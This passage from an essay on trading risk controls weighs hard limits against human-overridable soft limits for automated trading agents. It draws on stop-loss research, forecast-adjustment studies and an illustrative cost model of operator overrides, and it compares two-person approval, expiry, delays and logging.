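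The week is better evidence against limits that force a sale than against hard limits in general. A limit that only stopped a fund from adding to its positions would not have forced any sales. Even a tight limit that forced a sale on August 7 would have cost the fund less than $1 million more than doing nothing. But the loss that day was only a little over twice the strategy's typical daily move in 2006, so such a limit would also have closed the positions in some ordinary weeks.

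Khandani and Lo describe their conclusions as tentative because they had no access to the funds' own records. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), a follow-up using transaction data, traced the main wave of selling to the morning of August 6, after a smaller one on August 1. It also suggested that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew from the market beginning on August 8, which would help explain why prices moved so far.

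### When stopping pays

Whether it pays to stop after a loss depends on what prices tend to do next. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, analysed rules that move an investor into a safer asset after a set loss and back again after a recovery. If past returns contain no information about future ones, such a rule changes the average return by:

−(share of time out of the investment) × (its expected return − the return on cash)

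If shares return 8% a year on average, cash returns 3%, and the rule keeps the investor in cash a fifth of the time, it costs one percentage point a year. It costs more if prices tend to bounce back, as they did in August 2007, because the investor misses the recovery. If the tendency for losses to continue is strong enough, the rule can raise the average return.

Kaminski and Lo also tested such rules on US share and Treasury bond futures from 1993 to 2011. Rules that reacted over days mostly lost money, while some that reacted over months raised returns and reduced risk. Bonds did well in those years, which must have improved the results of any rule that moved money into them.

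A lower average return may be worth accepting for safety, as it is when investors buy insurance. In a thesis on US shares, Dai (2021) found that stop-loss rules gave poorer average returns than a benchmark portfolio but reduced the risk of large losses, especially in falling markets.

These results are about sound strategies that have had bad luck. Kaminski and Lo assume that the investment is expected to earn more than cash, and a malfunctioning agent is not. Another part of their analysis fits that case better, because it lets an investment switch unpredictably between a good state and a bad one. Applied to an agent that is either working or faulty, a stop pays if the agent is faulty for at least this share of the time it spends stopped:

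(return when working − return on cash) ÷ (return when working − return when faulty)

Suppose a working agent earns 0.05% a day, cash earns 0.01%, and a faulty agent loses 2% a day. Stopping the agent then breaks even if the stop is right about 2% of the time (0.04 ÷ 2.05). If a faulty agent lost only 0.05% a day, the stop would have to be right 40% of the time. Hard limits are therefore easiest to justify against faults that cause severe losses and hardest to justify against ordinary losing streaks.

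### Moving the decision to someone else

A limit that nobody can lift during trading still depends on someone's judgement. At Merrill Lynch, that was the judgement of managers who benefited from loose limits. Elster later raised a similar doubt about his own theory in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), arguing that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves.

Still, people can make better decisions about limits between trading sessions, when they have time to test a limit and have no losing position to rescue.

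People set a limit differently when they know nobody can lift it. A manager who fears blocking a client's largest legitimate order will set the limit high enough to allow it, which also lets through mistaken orders of the same size. If an operator can approve unusual orders, the manager can set the limit closer to normal trading. An override can therefore lead to tighter limits, but only if the operator is good at judging which orders to let through.

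### How well people overrule a program

There is little direct evidence on that skill in trading, partly because firms have often not tracked overrides. Sales forecasting can serve as a substitute, since staff regularly change a program's forecasts and the firm later learns which version was more accurate. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied about 66,000 forecasts at three manufacturers and a retailer. Staff adjusted about a fifth of them, usually because they thought they had information the program lacked, such as a planned promotion.

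| Adjustment | Average error before | Average error after | Adjusted in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 21% |

Forecasts became more accurate when staff lowered them and less accurate when staff raised them. The measure exaggerates this difference somewhat, because a forecast can exceed actual sales by more than 100% but can't fall short of them by more than 100%. The researchers attribute much of the remaining difference to optimism.

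For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. The typical adjustment helped, but a minority of large mistakes outweighed the benefit. Overriding a trading limit could easily follow the same pattern, with many small savings and an occasional large loss, and an operator who remembers mostly the savings will overestimate their own skill.

In a larger study, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found only modest benefits. Adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of the products, and there was only weak evidence that staff made good use of information the program lacked.

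This evidence may not fully apply to traders, because the people studied were forecasters and weren't losing millions of dollars while they decided. But the results suggest trusting people more when they want to be cautious than when they want to be bold. They also suggest asking operators what they know that the program doesn't. For example, an operator who knows that the client confirmed an order by phone has a reason to lift a limit, but one who is sure the price will recover is only offering a rival forecast.

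### A simple model

The main considerations fit into a short calculation. It is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate for any real firm.

Each time a limit blocks an agent, there is a probability p that the block is correct. Letting a harmful action through costs B, and a mistaken stop costs C. The operator lifts a share h of the mistaken stops, which helps, and a share f of the correct ones, which does harm. The power to override saves money on average if:

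(1 − p) × h × C > p × f × B

Suppose that one block in five is correct, that the harm a correct block prevents would cost $400 million, and that a mistaken block costs $5 million. If the operator lifts a share h of the mistaken blocks and a share f of the correct ones, the override saves an average of 0.8 × h × $5 million, or $4 million × h, per block. It loses an average of 0.2 × f × $400 million, or $80 million × f. The override therefore pays only if h is more than 20 times f. An operator who lifts 90% of the mistaken blocks must lift fewer than 4.5% of the correct ones.

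Suppose the firm adds a second, hard limit further out, which stops the agent before the harm exceeds $20 million. The right side shrinks to $4 million × f, so the override pays as long as h is larger than f, meaning the operator does better than chance.

| Operator | h | f | Average cost per block, no outer limit | Average cost per block, with outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot override | 0% | 0% | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
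| Careful | 90% | 2% | $2.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Hurried | 90% | 30% | $24.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Lifts every block | 100% | 100% | $80.0 million | $4.0 million |

This is the case for putting soft limits inside hard ones. Without a hard outer limit, the firm has to be sure that its operator is careful, and being wrong about that is very expensive. With one, allowing overrides is better than forbidding them even if the operator is hurried, and the result is no worse than with a limit that nobody can lift even if the operator lifts every soft limit.

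The outer limit will sometimes block a legitimate order, a cost the table omits. With a careful operator, it saves about $1.5 million per block. If it wrongly stopped a useful order once in every ten blocks, at $5 million each time, it would cost an average of $0.5 million per block and still be worthwhile.

The result also depends heavily on how often the inner limit is right. If only one block in 100 is correct, an operator without an outer limit could lift every block and still save money, because mistaken stops would cost an average of $4.95 million per block, while the harm from lifting the blocks would average only $4 million. The limit would be so badly set that the firm would be better off without it, and the saving would not be evidence of the operator's good judgement.

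The model ignores the ways these quantities affect one another. Because of alert fatigue, f tends to rise as p falls. A larger position creates more pressure to lift the limit, so f may be highest when B is largest. Traders who expect overrides may also take risks they would otherwise avoid, as would be expected from Kydland and Prescott's argument. All three effects make an unrestricted override less attractive than the formula implies.

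### Four ways to restrict an override

A firm that allows overrides can make them harder to misuse by requiring a second person's approval, making each override expire, delaying any loosening of limits, or keeping a log for later review.

| Procedure | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Catches one person's misjudgement | The second person may agree without looking |
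| Expiry | Stops a temporary change from becoming permanent | Does not limit losses before it expires |
| Delay on loosening only | Gives people time to calm down and check | Prolongs mistaken stops |
| Logging | Shows whether limits and operators are any good | Does not stop anything at the time |

**Two-person approval** can help a lot if the two people judge independently. Suppose each would lift 90% of mistaken stops (h) and 20% of correct ones (f). For one operator, the ratio of h to f is 4.5, far below the 20 required in the example without an outer limit. If both must agree, h falls to 81% and f to 4%, which raises the ratio to just over 20. But if the second person approves half of all requests without looking, f is 12% and the ratio is only about 7.

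The second person should therefore look at the orders before hearing the first person's explanation, and their bonus should not depend on the trading desk. They must also be awake and reachable, which the London Metal Exchange's managers were not on the night of the nickel surge. If nobody answers, the block should stay in place.

An override should **expire** after a set time, because people may forget to end it. Citigroup loosened a price control during the pandemic and left it that way for over two years. A fast agent could cause a disaster even in five minutes, so the override should also expire after a set amount of trading. An operator might allow one more order, or another $5 million of purchases, whichever the agent asked for. When the old limit returns, the agent may be holding more than it permits. The program should then block further purchases rather than sell the excess at once,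 because selling at once could cause the kind of forced sale that hurt funds in 2007.

**A delay on loosening** still lets the operator stop the agent or tighten a limit immediately. Suppose a mistaken stop costs $5 million over a full 390-minute trading day, and the cost builds up evenly. A ten-minute delay then costs about $128,000 per mistaken stop, or about $100,000 per block in the earlier example. The delay pays for itself if it lowers f by at least 0.13 percentage points without an outer limit, or about 2.6 points with one. Even the larger reduction is plausible if people use the time to check the order.

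An overnight delay, by contrast, means that nobody can override the limit for the rest of the day, so it suits changes to the limit itself better than requests to release a single order. In either case, orders that clearly reduce risk, such as the second half of a hedge, need a quicker route, because the cost of delaying them may rise unevenly.

**Logging** works slowly. A log may deter careless overrides if someone reads it, but the reminders in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment suggest that awareness of a rule does not necessarily change behavior. Its main use is to let a firm estimate p, h and f instead of guessing. Each entry should record who lifted the limit, what they knew and what happened next, and neither the agent nor the operator should be able to edit it.

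Even a good log takes a long time to show that an operator is careful. Suppose a firm reviews 500 blocks, finds that 100 were correct, and sees that the operator lifted none of those. If the operator's true f were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a clean record:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

The record is reassuring when f has to stay below 4.5%, but few firms will have 100 correct blocks to examine for each operator. They could gather evidence faster by running drills on a test system, mixing harmful orders with legitimate ones and recording which blocks the operator lifts. Operators who know they are in a drill will probably be more careful than usual, so firms should treat the results as a best case.
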